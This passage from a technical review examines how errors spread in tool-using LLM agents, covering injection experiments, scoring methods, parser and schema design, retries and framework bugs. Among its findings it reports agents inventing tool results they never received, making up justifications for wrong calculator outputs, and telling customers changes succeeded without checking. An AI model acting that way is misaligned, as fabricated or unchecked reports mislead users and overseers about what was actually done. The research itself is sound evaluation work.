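The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, an effect of the long context. The more wrong answers the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Task difficulty can't explain this additional decline, because the task stayed the same and the researchers chose the errors.

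They also tested several possible remedies:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Reduced the loss from long context, almost to zero above 200 billion parameters, but did not reduce self-conditioning |
| Thinking mode (Qwen3) | Eliminated self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong |
| Prompt to reason step by step, in models without a thinking mode | Accuracy still fell as the history contained more errors |
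| Prompt to verify the previous total | Helped Gemma3 models early on, but they used up their context sooner and then did worse; hardly helped Qwen3 thinking models |
| Keeping only the most recent turns | Improved accuracy, and more so with fewer turns |
| Majority vote over several answers | Improved accuracy only slightly |

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of thinking. Reinforcement learning may train a model to solve the task rather than continue the pattern in its context. The setup also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. If the second explanation is right, a framework that keeps old reasoning in the prompt might lose some of the benefit.

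Verification failed partly because it is itself a long task with many chances for error. The thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating the total.

Dropping old turns works well for a running total, because the model needs only the latest value. But a coding agent that lost its early turns might also lose the user's requirements. To avoid that, a framework would have to remove only the errors, which requires knowing where they are.

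Self-conditioning's contribution to failures in real agents is less certain. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failed runs and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form) resembled self-conditioning. They planted no errors in these runs, and they acknowledge that judging whether a step in them is correct is subjective. Their controlled experiment shows that errors in the history can cause new ones, but not how much of the stickiness in TRAVERSE comes from this effect.

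### Do hazard rates rise or fall?

Others have tried to infer how errors accumulate from success rates on tasks of different lengths. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, plots an agent's success rate against the time that people need for each task. The quantity in dispute is the hazard rate, the chance that the agent fails in the next minute of the task, given that it has not failed yet. (Minutes here are minutes of human work.)

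Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts how the dispute began. In 2025, Toby Ord observed that a constant hazard rate explained METR's data well. Each agent then has a half-life h, and its success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 19 minutes.

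Later analyses fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here, s sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if κ = 1, falls during the task if κ < 1, and rises if κ > 1. One analysis estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. In February 2026, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant half-life and concluded that hazard rates decline as a task goes on.

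Zhao argues that the curves can't support this conclusion, because each point on them averages over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate is 75% on 10-minute tasks, 62% at 20 minutes, 52% at 40 and 47% at 80. The hazard rate is constant within every task, but the curve flattens as if the rate were falling, because nearly all the successes at longer durations come from the easier tasks.

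Zhao proves a more general result for the type of curve that METR fits. A curve with slope β can arise from any Weibull shape k within the tasks that is at least β, given a suitable mix of difficulties. A slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a hazard rate that falls (k = 0.9), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2).

Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. With a constant hazard rate, two runs of a 30-minute task both succeed as often as one run of a 60-minute task, because in both cases the agent must work for a total of 60 minutes without failing. In general, the chance that two runs of a task of length t both succeed equals the success rate for one run of a task of length 2^(1/k) · t. The more often two runs of a task have the same outcome, the higher the estimate of k.

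Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data. No 95% interval in the main analyses lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard rate. In the older release, the intervals for all five leading models indicated a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The result was weaker in the newer release, where the same comparison indicated a rising rate for three of the five leading models with enough data. On tasks that METR had timed with real people, the intervals did not indicate a rising rate for any of the ten leading models.

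These estimates rest on strong assumptions, including that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Evaluators can't test this with METR's data, because no task appears in them at two lengths. Zhao notes that an estimate of k above 1 could mean that errors compound within a task, or that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. To tell which is true, evaluators would have to run the same task repeatedly at several lengths. Until they do, METR's curves are a poor basis for deciding whether an agent becomes more or less reliable as it works.

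### A proof that distortion grows linearly

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, offer a mathematical guarantee. They score each response after a tool call with a distortion Δₜ between 0 (perfect) and 1, which combines missing or incorrect facts with a measure of difference in meaning. The total over T calls is

D(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

They prove that the expected total grows at most linearly, and that the actual total is unlikely to exceed the expected one by more than a multiple of √T. They conclude that errors cannot grow exponentially.

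The limit is linear because each response's error score is at most 1, so the total over T responses can't exceed T, even if every response is completely wrong. The total also doesn't determine how the run ends, because one wrong account number can ruin a payment after nine perfect calls.

The real content of the proof is the √T limit, which uses a martingale. This is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. Here, the sequence consists of the best available predictions of the final total, updated after each response. If no single response can move the prediction by more than a fixed amount, a standard inequality limits how far the final total can stray from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − η, the excess stays below

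√(2T(1 + C)² ln(1/η)), where C = α / (1 − βB)

In this formula, α measures how strongly one response can affect later ones, β measures how much of that influence remains after each further step, and B is the number of later queries a response can affect directly. The proof requires βB to be less than 1, so that the influence of any response fades.

Agents often violate this condition. In the website run, the failed `cd` at step 2 was still affecting the agent's work at step 23. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the median gap between an error's origin and its visible symptom was about two thirds of the run.

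Even where the condition holds, the limit is loose for short runs. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, Qwen2-7B accumulated an average distortion of 5.26 over 10 calls. Even if responses had no influence on later ones (α = 0), the formula would add a margin of 7.7 at 95% confidence. The resulting limit of about 13 is above the largest possible total of 10, so it rules out nothing. At an average distortion of about 0.5 per call, the limit starts to rule out some outcomes after about 24 calls with α = 0, and after about 450 with α = 1, β = 0.7 and B = 1.

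The experiments don't test whether influence fades in real agents. Fan and colleagues used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, tools that returned fixed responses from a cache, and a program that made each new query depend on earlier ones with a chosen probability β. They set β to 0.7 in the main experiment, and the values they then estimated from the results, between 0.68 and 0.71, largely reproduce that setting.

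One practical recommendation is to check the agent against an authoritative source about every 9 steps. An influence takes that long to fall below 5% of its original strength if 70% of it remains after each step. The interval wasn't chosen by comparing different intervals, and the proof behind it assumes that each check removes every earlier error. A developer should choose the interval based on how long errors last in the agent's own trajectories and how often a check actually removes them.

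## Planting an error to measure how far it spreads

In error injection, an evaluator plants a known error in one run of a task and compares the outcome with that of a run by the same model on the same task without the planted error. Sinha and colleagues used this method in their running-total experiment.

Experiments that plant an error in a tool-using agent's run give widely different results for how far the error spreads. In one, a single wrong argument made agents fail more than half of the tasks they had solved without it. In another, agents still answered correctly in 87.5% of runs after receiving a corrupted tool output. Both results can be right, because the measured spread depends heavily on where evaluators plant the error, which runs they include and how they score them.

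### Where to plant the error

One way to plant an error is to change an argument after the model has written its tool call but before the tool runs. *Auditing Automated Evaluation, Error Propagation, and Runtime Mitigation in Tool-Using Language Agents* (Gurram, 2026) replaces one important argument in the first call with a wrong value that the schema accepts, so nothing signals an error. For example, when the user asks about the weather in London, the tool might receive "Manchester".

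Evaluators can also let the tool run correctly, then change the observation the model receives. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early test of silent tool errors, gave models arithmetic problems and a broken calculator that changed a digit, the magnitude or the sign of the correct answer. Models often copied the wrong result and invented a justification for it, and some did much worse than with no calculator. A short warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model reasoned step by step.

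The evaluator can also plant an error in a third place, the history, by editing the record of earlier steps and letting the agent continue from there. *ParaRecover* (2026) plants 14 types of error this way and separates errors in the previous round from those that have already spread over several rounds. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) also alters the tool descriptions, the user's request and the feedback from the runtime environment.

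Results from planting an error in one place don't carry over to another. In the London example, the model's request was right and the framework ran something else, so the framework added the error. A model that wrote "Manchester" itself would probably have misread the question, and a forecast for Manchester would then match that misreading. A planted wrong argument may therefore be easier for the model to notice than one it wrote itself.

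### One wrong argument in 1,085 pairs of runs

Gurram's main experiment used seven proprietary models, including GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, with simulated tools for things like weather and calendars. Each pair consists of two runs of one task by one model, one clean and one with the planted argument:

| | Injected run correct | Injected run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run correct | 230 | 286 |
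| Clean run wrong | 47 | 522 |

The error rate was 52.4% in the clean runs and 74.5% in the injected ones. The risk difference is the second rate minus the first. Pairs with the same outcome in both runs cancel out, so only the discordant pairs, those with different outcomes, contribute to it:

(286 − 47) / 1,085 = 22.0 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from 18.4 to 25.5 points. If the planted argument had no effect, the discordant pairs would split about evenly, and the probability of a split as uneven as 286 to 47 would be about 6 × 10⁻⁴³ by McNemar's test.

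A wrong argument rarely helps an agent, so the 47 pairs that went from wrong to right mostly reflect chance variation between runs. Gurram set the models' temperature to zero, which should make their output as repeatable as possible, but in a related test two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini still disagreed on about 15% of the labels. Some of the 286 pairs would therefore have flipped without any planted error. The risk difference allows for this by subtracting the flips in the other direction, while the simpler figure of 55.4% of solved tasks becoming wrong (286 of 516) includes the chance flips.

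Many of the planted arguments never took effect because the agent made no valid call. In 376 pairs, the injected run executed at least one call and none of its calls failed validation. The error rate in these pairs rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. This is closer to the effect of a wrong argument once a tool has acted on it. But Gurram treats the figure as descriptive because he selected the pairs by what happened in the injected run, which the planted error may have influenced.

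The 286 injected runs that went from correct to wrong ended as follows:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Agent never repeated the call with the correct argument | 157 |
| Task incomplete | 48 |
| Agent refused to answer | 39 |
| Agent fabricated a tool result | 27 |
| Answer contained wrong values | 9 |
| Call did not fit the schema | 6 |

In 152 of the 157 runs in the top row, the agent's own arguments were correct, so the planted argument caused the error. In 135, the answer also contained values that the correct observation doesn't support, such as Manchester's weather in a reply about London. The table counts refusals as errors, although a refusal usually does less harm than a confident answer about the wrong city.

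All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. The method and its sensitivity to scoring will stay relevant longer.

### How scoring changes the result

Gurram scored these runs with a deterministic validator, a program that contains no language model. The simulated tools always return the same output for the same input, so the validator can compare each run with the correct calls and observations. It has four components:

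- Tools: did the agent call the tools that the task requires?
- Parameters: did the calls run with the right arguments?
- State: did the run leave the environment as the task requires?
- Answer: do the correct observations support the values in the final answer?

Little of the effect comes from the parameter check alone, which a planted argument fails automatically unless the agent repeats the call. The final answer was also wrong in 135 of the 157 runs where the agent never repeated the call. Counting the other 22 as correct would lower the effect only from 22 to 20 points.

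Other scoring methods gave very different results on the same pairs. The last column below follows from the counts of discordant pairs.

| Scorer | Error rate, clean | Error rate, injected | Difference (points) | Correct clean runs that stayed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 | 45% |
| Panel of three model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini as sole judge | 51.4% | 56.0% | +4.6 | 70% |
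| String match | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 | 89% |

The string match accepts any answer that contains at least one content word of more than three letters from the reference. An answer about the wrong city usually still contains one, so string matching misses the damage. This doesn't explain why the planted error appears to help.

The model judges failed for a different reason. The references describe what a good answer should cover but don't contain the answer, so a judge cannot tell whether a particular temperature is right. The panel marked two thirds of the clean runs wrong, which left few correct runs for the error to spoil. By the panel's verdicts, the planted argument lowered DeepSeek-V3's error rate by 6.3 points, whereas the validator's results showed an increase of 32.6 points. Comparing the judges' verdicts with those of Gurram's human annotators would not have exposed the problem,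 because the annotators worked from the same references.

The validator has weaknesses too. Gurram developed its rules while looking at some of the data it would score. The validator also works only with tools whose correct output an evaluator can reproduce. A live web search, for example, would need a saved copy of the results.

A good score can also hide the effect of corrupted observations. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) replayed 23-step financial-advice conversations with clean market data and with data corrupted to make risky investments look safe. With the corrupted data, a standard measure of ranking quality stayed about the same or rose, even though the share of turns with a product too risky for the user increased from 46–78% to 65–93%, depending on the model. The measure gives each product the same grade for every user, so it ignores how much each user can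 afford to lose. When Wu and colleagues gave unsuitable products a grade of zero, the agents kept only 51–74% of their clean score. They made the corruption deliberately extreme, so the experiment is better evidence about the score than about how agents cope with ordinary faults.

### Why an agent that makes no calls looks robust

In the clean runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash passed the string match on 63.4% of the tasks and the validator on 5.6%. It ran no tools in 94% of these runs, and in 51% it presented a result that no tool had returned. Its answers mentioned the city or event in the question, which was enough to pass the string match.

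The planted argument also seemed to have almost no effect on this model, with a risk difference of 0.6 points. In 165 of its 175 injected runs, the model executed no call, so there was nothing to corrupt, and it was wrong about 95% of the time with or without the error. GPT-4o-mini's small difference of 2.9 points has a similar explanation, since it executed no call in 95 of its 175 injected runs. For the other five models, the difference was between 24.6 and 36.0 points. Measuring only the damage done by the error would make the two models that used their tools least look the most robust.

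Earlier versions of Gurram's paper contained a related mistake. Gurram divided each run into stages: the error enters a call, the altered call changes the execution, and the final answer is wrong. He used these stages to estimate that an error reached the answer with a probability of about 0.62, and to conclude that a model's ability to reject errors was unrelated to its ability to recover from them.

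Gurram reread the scoring code and found that a run counted as reaching the middle stage only if the string match had already marked its answer wrong. The scoring rule therefore partly guaranteed the step from that stage to a wrong answer. In most of the runs that qualified, the agent's own malformed call had failed, so the planted value was never executed. The planted value appeared in 1.9% of these runs' answers, compared with 22.1% where the corrupted call had executed without an error. The supposed rejection rate mainly measured whether the model had made a call at all (correlation −0.97). Gurram withdrew both conclusions and replaced the stages with the paired comparison.

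### Why another experiment found far more recovery

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, treats the question as one of belief revision, meaning whether an agent revises what it has accepted when later evidence contradicts it. The experiment starts from successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. It replaces one tool output that the answer depends on with a corrupted version, then lets the agent continue with tools that return uncorrupted outputs. The 3,175 corrupted runs covered three models and six kinds of corruption.

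Of the runs that received a verdict, 87.5% still reached the correct answer. In nearly two thirds of these (54.8% of all runs with a verdict), the agent did not acknowledge that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but usually did not notice when fluent text was false.

Only 25.5% of Gurram's injected runs were correct. Gurram included tasks that the models failed even without an injected error, while the HotpotQA experiment left them out. Among the tasks that Gurram's models solved in the clean run, 45% stayed correct after the injection, which closes nearly a third of the gap between the two experiments.

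Where the error occurs probably matters as well. Gurram corrupted the first call, before the agent had any other evidence, and the agent could recover only by repeating a call that seemed to have worked. A HotpotQA agent resumes from a partly finished run and may find the right fact in its next search. Its model may also have learned the fact in training, since HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, but could not have learned a simulated weather forecast that way.

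A correct answer after a corrupted observation can therefore mean that the agent found the error, or that it never relied on the tool. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests reliance on tools directly. In 750 of its 1,000 tasks, a tool returns a value that contradicts what a model is likely to remember, and the model should use the returned value. The other 250 need no tool. The benchmark separates four failures: skipping the call, ignoring the result, adding invented data to it, and calling a tool unnecessarily. The best of 19 models, Grok 4.3, used the tool properly in 86.3% of the tasks that required one, and most of its failures were skipped calls. Llama 3.1 8B ignored the result in 30% of these tasks. Ignoring tools counts as a failure here, but could be mistaken for recovery in the HotpotQA experiment. An evaluator needs both kinds of test to distinguish an agent that weighs tool results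 from one that ignores them.

The model made a large difference in the HotpotQA experiment. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%. In Gurram's experiment, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini still lost 24.6 points, so a stronger model is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Scoring could account for much of the rest. On Gurram's own pairs, the share of solved tasks that stayed correct ranges from 45% with the validator to 89% with the string match, and the higher figure is close to the recovery rate on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA figure may still be right, since its questions have short, definite answers, which are much easier to judge than a report on the weather. But it measures whether the final answer was right, while the validator also checks whether the agent obtained it properly.

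### Whether the agent could have noticed

He, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *SSCBench* that an agent that spreads an error often can't be assumed to have ignored the evidence against it, because the agent decides which tools to call and may never see that evidence. They planted four kinds of false observation in simulated shop and airline tasks. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which are more recent than Gurram's. Each model first had to solve the task without the error.

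In one of the four, the airline's tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it has not. An agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of the 101, they never saw the unchanged reservation. In 27, they saw it only after relying on the report, for example by telling the customer that the change had gone through. In the remaining 17, they relied on the report despite evidence they already had.

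GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation before using the report in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report in only one, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never reread it in 30 runs. In some runs, the interface included a cue to read the reservation back. When He and colleagues removed the cue, the number of runs that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. A framework can therefore stop some errors from spreading just by prompting the agent to check.

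Agents sometimes fail to correct an error even when they have the evidence to detect it. Another planted error moved the return date of a round trip to before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same observation, but the agents used the impossible date in all 149 runs.

He and colleagues also distinguish three things that evaluators tend to call recovery: prevention, where the agent never relies on the error; revision, where it later stops believing the error; and repair, where it undoes the consequences. In the runs with the false report, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late had stopped endorsing the error by the end. Of the 17 that saw the evidence early but relied on the report anyway, 14 still endorsed the error at the end. These counts don't measure whether any agent repaired the reservation.

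### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted faults in other experiments are often easy to notice, for instance because a function stops working. But an agent's own error can be harder to notice because it may produce a success message, as when the agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) therefore collected 129 errors that agents had made in ordinary attempts at tasks. They saved the state just after each error and had 12 models continue from it, with varying amounts of help.

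Even the best model fully recovered in only 16% of its runs without help, and in 27% with guidance on how to repair the error. To recover fully, the agent must correct the error, leave everything else intact and finish the task. In conversations with a customer, it must also mention the error. Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 of the errors, proved that 15 could not be fixed, and left another 57 undecided. With guidance, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol fully recovered from 13 of 18 telecom and banking errors that had a known fix.

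In AppWorld, a simulation of personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place. Some of them left a duplicate payment. An evaluator who looked only at task success would have counted all 40 as recoveries.

### Running an injection experiment

A developer who wants to know how far errors spread in a particular agent can proceed as follows:

1. Choose an error that the agent actually makes, preferably from its own failed runs, and plant it where it would normally arise. Write down the true value and which observation could reveal the error. If no tool available to the agent can reveal it, the experiment can measure damage but not recovery.

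2. Run every task at least twice without the error. The disagreement between clean runs shows how many flips to expect by chance. With a single clean run, it is easy to blame the planted error for ordinary variation.

3. For an error in the middle of a run, save the state and continue from it in both versions, so that they share the same history. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, use this method to test a remedy. They show the agent an outdated observation, then continue once with a fresh look at the environment and once without. They count rescued and spoiled runs separately, because a small average gain can conceal many of both.

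4. Keep tasks that the agent fails without the error, and report the solved ones separately. Xiao and colleagues give results for all 106 tasks in which they could plant the error as well as for the 93 that had succeeded without it. A sample made up only of successes leaves out the tasks on which the agent was already struggling.

5. Confirm in the log that the error took effect. Report runs without a valid call as a separate group, but don't drop them from the main comparison, since the error may have changed what the agent did next.

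6. Score the actions and the final state as well as the answer, and test the scorer on runs whose outcome is certain. Gurram found that the stored solution contradicted the question in 38% of the tasks that the validator could check. He and colleagues gave a model judge an exact description of the planted error, and it still reported that agents had relied on the error in 16 of 20 runs in which they had not.

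7. Report the discordant pairs in both directions, and specify whether "recovery" means prevention, revision or repair. For an agent that can spend money or change records, repair is usually the one that matters, and only the final state of those records can confirm it.

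## Setting up tool calls: parsers, schemas and error messages

Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed unaffected by planted errors because it hardly ever ran a tool, and the framework's parser was a major reason for that. Whoever sets up the layer between the model's text and the tools decides what happens to a malformed request, what feedback the model gets about it, and how a run can end.

### How a parser turns a guess into a result

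Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, describes the parser behind the wrong-argument experiment. The model writes plain text in a fixed format, in which one kind of line requests an action and another gives the final answer. The model is supposed to request an action and wait for the result, but nothing in this framework made it stop writing. A run could therefore go wrong as follows:

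1. The model requests the weather in London.
2. In the same output, it writes a final answer containing a temperature it has made up.
3. The parser finds both lines and gives priority to the final answer.
4. The framework ends the run and reports the temperature. The weather tool never runs.

Nine proprietary models made no tool call in 469 of their 1,350 runs with a planted error. In 462 of those 469 runs, the model had written an action and a final answer together. A model used as a judge classified 272 of the 469 answers as fabricated tool results. The rest did not claim a tool result, in some cases because the answer was only a placeholder.

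Across the 13 models Gurram tested, the share of runs with a fabricated result ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These figures come from a simple program that flags answers that report a result when no tool returned one. The program misses about a third of the cases that the model judge flags, so the true rates are probably higher. The judge flagged 65.5% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's runs.

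The model matters as well as the parser, since GPT-4o called a tool in all 50 of its runs with the same parser. But changing the interface can change a model's behavior considerably. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this parser and in 93.5% with native function calling, where the serving software returns tool calls as structured data, separate from the text. This comparison covers only one model. Native function calling also normally gives the model the tools' schemas, so the parser may not explain the whole difference.

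Gurram's use of simulated tools doesn't seem to explain the fabrications. In a separate pilot, four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, such as web search and a Python interpreter. They fabricated results in 13.8% of the runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of the runs with real tools.

Gurram suggests three fixes: using native function calling, setting a stop sequence (a string at which the model stops generating) right after the action, or rejecting any final answer that follows an action the framework has not run. Rejecting the answer works with any model because the framework enforces the rule itself.

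Parsers also differ in how strict a format they require. Rombaut found ten output parsers in SWE-agent, a coding framework from 2024, and 13 edit formats in Aider, which selects one to suit the model. In AutoCodeRover, the model describes searches in ordinary language, and a second model call converts the description into a structured request, with up to five retries. The first call therefore doesn't have to follow a strict format, but the second can misinterpret the description.

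Five of Rombaut's 13 frameworks edit files by exact string replacement, in which the model supplies the old text and the new text. If the model gets the old text wrong, it usually doesn't match anything in the file and the edit fails visibly. An edit by line number would instead overwrite whatever is on that line.

### What a schema can and cannot catch

Validating a call against its schema catches unknown tool names, wrong argument names, missing fields and values of the wrong type. These errors are easy to correct because the framework finds them before the tool runs.

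The prompt also needs to include the schema. Gurram's prompt listed the tools' names and descriptions but not their arguments, and showed the call format with a placeholder, `{"param": "value"}`. Models wrote wrong argument names, such as `duration` instead of `duration_minutes`, or copied `param` from the placeholder. GPT-4o-mini made at least one invalid call in 79 of 175 runs.

When Gurram added the schemas to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on tasks without a planted error rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The share of runs with at least two validation or tool errors fell from 23% (139 of 600) to 2.7%, so the validator had mostly been catching errors that the original prompt had caused.

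Validation doesn't catch values that are valid but wrong. Gurram planted such values in 374 calls, and 3.2% of those runs reached a second validation or tool error, compared with 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without a planted value. Placeholders also get through. Wang and colleagues found agents passing `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` as a key, or `path_to_local_copy` as a file path, to tools that then reported success. Both values are strings, so a schema that requires a string accepts them.

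Unlike validation, constrained decoding prevents malformed calls from occurring. It restricts the model, token by token, to text that fits a given grammar. But it may replace a visible error with a silent one, since a model that doesn't know a required value must still write something of the right type. Making the field optional or adding a separate tool for asking the user can reduce this risk.

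To check the value itself, the framework has to compare it with something, such as the user's request. If the user asked about London, a call for Manchester is suspicious. In Gurram's data, this kind of check separated altered calls from unaltered ones, though partly because the planted values were designed to differ from the request. It would be less useful for values that the agent has to look up during the run, such as an order number.

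### What an error message should contain

When a tool or validator rejects a call, the model needs enough information to write a different one. In the flight-booking example, the message gave the rule, that dates must be in the future, and a fact the model lacked, today's date. "Invalid date" would have been much less useful, because `12/12/2024` was in the required format. A good message contains:

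- the tool and argument at fault, with the value received
- the rule that the call broke, including the permitted values if there are only a few
- any fact the model needs to choose a better value
- whether the call changed anything before it failed

This list is based on how the loop works rather than on a trial of different wordings, but some evidence suggests that explicit errors help. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment with faulty tools in which agents reported the problem 91% of the time when the tool returned an error, and 59% of the time when it returned a wrong but believable value. A tool that can detect a bad result should therefore return an error instead of the result.

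SWE-agent is an early example of combining a check with a useful message. It runs a linter on each edit, discards edits that introduce syntax errors, and shows the model what was wrong so that it can try again. According to figures that Wang and colleagues cite, 90.5% of GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded, but the rate fell to 57.2% after one failed edit. If both figures count from an edit's first attempt, about 22% of first attempts failed, and the model left more than two fifths of those unrepaired.

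Difficult edits are more likely to fail on both the first and second attempts, and the failed attempt stays in the context, where self-conditioning may make another error more likely. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the messages were unhelpful. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models probably recover more often. The design is still sound because without the check, the broken code would have stayed in the file.

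Rejected calls are among the few errors that a framework can locate with certainty. Mini-swe-agent adds a message about each format error to the history and continues the run. A framework could instead delete the rejected call once a corrected one succeeds, to remove the error from the context, but the model would also lose the explanation and might repeat the mistake later.

### When to try again

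Retrying an identical request makes sense only if the cause of the failure may have gone away, as with a timeout or a rate limit. A tool that rejects a date in the past will reject it every time, which is why Cursor's three identical booking requests all failed. The framework should retry requests that fail for temporary reasons, up to a limit, and send rejections back to the model.

Timeouts carry a further risk, because the request may have succeeded before the connection failed. For example, if an agent pays an invoice but the confirmation gets lost, it may pay twice if it tries again.

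Conventional software avoids this with an idempotency key, an identifier sent with each request. If the server receives the same key again, it returns the first result and does not repeat the action. Wang and colleagues point out that this is less reliable with agents, because the model writes the request anew and may change it, for instance by wording the payment note differently. A key computed from the text of the request would then change too, and the server would treat the request as a second payment.

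Wang and colleagues cite two benchmarks from 2026 that measure such duplicates:

| Benchmark | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LIMBO | A write is still in progress or arrives twice | Frontier models duplicated it in 56% to 74% of episodes |
| LIMBO | Every write carries an idempotency key | Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% |
| UndoBench | The agent simply retries after losing a confirmation | Duplicates in 53% of trials |

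Both benchmarks create these situations deliberately, so duplicates should be much rarer in everyday use. But the results suggest that a developer can't rely on the model to notice that an action may already have happened.

The framework can store the original request and its key, and resend both unchanged when it retries automatically. If the model has rewritten the request, the framework can't easily tell whether it is a retry or a second payment, so it should check whether the first payment went through before allowing another. If a person approved only the original version, the framework should also ask for approval of the rewritten one.

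Restoring an agent from a saved checkpoint creates the same problem, because the agent may repeat actions it took after the checkpoint. Wang and colleagues describe a security analysis that examined five frameworks and demonstrated double payments caused this way.

### Faults in the framework itself

A framework also needs a defined way to end a run that it can't continue. Without one, 25 of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When ended with an answer that no agent had written.

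Wang and colleagues traced these crashes to the provider's content filter. The orchestrator regularly asks its model to update a progress ledger, a record of whether the team is advancing or stuck. When the filter rejected one of these requests, the orchestrator's loop ended, but the script running the experiment still printed a final answer. None of the 126 runs from the other system in the dataset ended this way. Anyone who scores only the answers will count these crashes as wrong answers by the agents. The script should have left the answer blank and recorded that the provider had stopped the run.

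In *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026) examined 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. More than half (222) caused a crash or an error message. Others were harder to notice: 20 made steps run in the wrong order, end early or go missing; 14 silently ignored a user's setting; and 12 produced incomplete or incorrect logs.

By cause, 48 of the bugs came from a mismatch between the framework and a model or its interface. In 25 of these, the framework sent a request that the model could not handle properly, and in 19 it failed to process the model's response. Another 24 bugs gave the agent a faulty prompt, history or other context. In several cases, the framework spoiled a run in which the model had done nothing wrong:

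| Framework | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Failed to join the parts of a tool call that Qwen3 sent in pieces | A correct call became unusable |
| AutoGen | Sent several system messages to a Gemini model that responded only to the last | The model did not act on the earlier instructions |
| SmolAgents | Gave the manager agent the argument name `request` when the tool expected `task` | The manager could not delegate |
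| AutoGen | Left the available tools out of its log | Developers could not see what the model had to choose from |

SmolAgents had a fault similar to the one in Gurram's parser. When a user asked for two web searches in parallel, the manager agent returned a final answer before it had collected all the results. This happened in the framework's tool-calling agent, so structured calls alone don't prevent premature answers.

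Developers included tests with 47% of their fixes to the layer that communicates with models, compared with 66% for the layer that coordinates agents, although the model layer had more bugs. Changing frameworks may not help much, because 16 of the 35 bugs that the researchers looked for in other frameworks had a counterpart in at least one of them.

Finished products have similar problems. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,864 bug reports for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The bugs affected the tool invocation stage in 37.6% of the reports and the command execution stage in 25%. In 325 reports, the cause was a request that an interface rejected because of a schema mismatch or an invalid parameter. One Codex user reported that the program displayed a patch but did not apply it.

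Only 10% of the reports traced the problem to the model's behavior. Models may cause a larger share of all errors, because users rarely report a model's wrong answer as a bug in the product.

Developers also add bugs when they build agents on these frameworks. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,268 posts and code samples about such bugs. Parsing bugs made up 3.6% of those on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, but 0.5% of those on GitHub, where the code is usually more mature. Islam and colleagues suggest that developers tend to run into parsing bugs when they first build an agent. Failures that left no message were more common on GitHub (5.6%) than on Stack Overflow (1.6%).

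All three studies count only faults that somebody noticed and reported, so they probably undercount silent ones. A parser that returns a made-up temperature doesn't crash, and its output looks like a normal answer.

### Settings to inspect

A developer can test several of these settings with a dummy tool that returns a random code. If the agent reports a code when the tool did not run, it has fabricated the result. The developer can then make the tool reject a call, time out or fail completely, and compare the log with the final answer.

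| Setting | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Action and final answer in one output | The framework does not accept the answer before the action has run |
| Schemas | The prompt contains the same schemas that the validator uses |
| Rejected calls | The model receives the reason, marked as an error |
| Retries | The framework repeats only temporary failures, up to a limit |
| Writes | Each write has a key that stays the same when the framework resends it |
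| Abnormal endings | A crash, content filter or step limit produces its own status and no invented answer |
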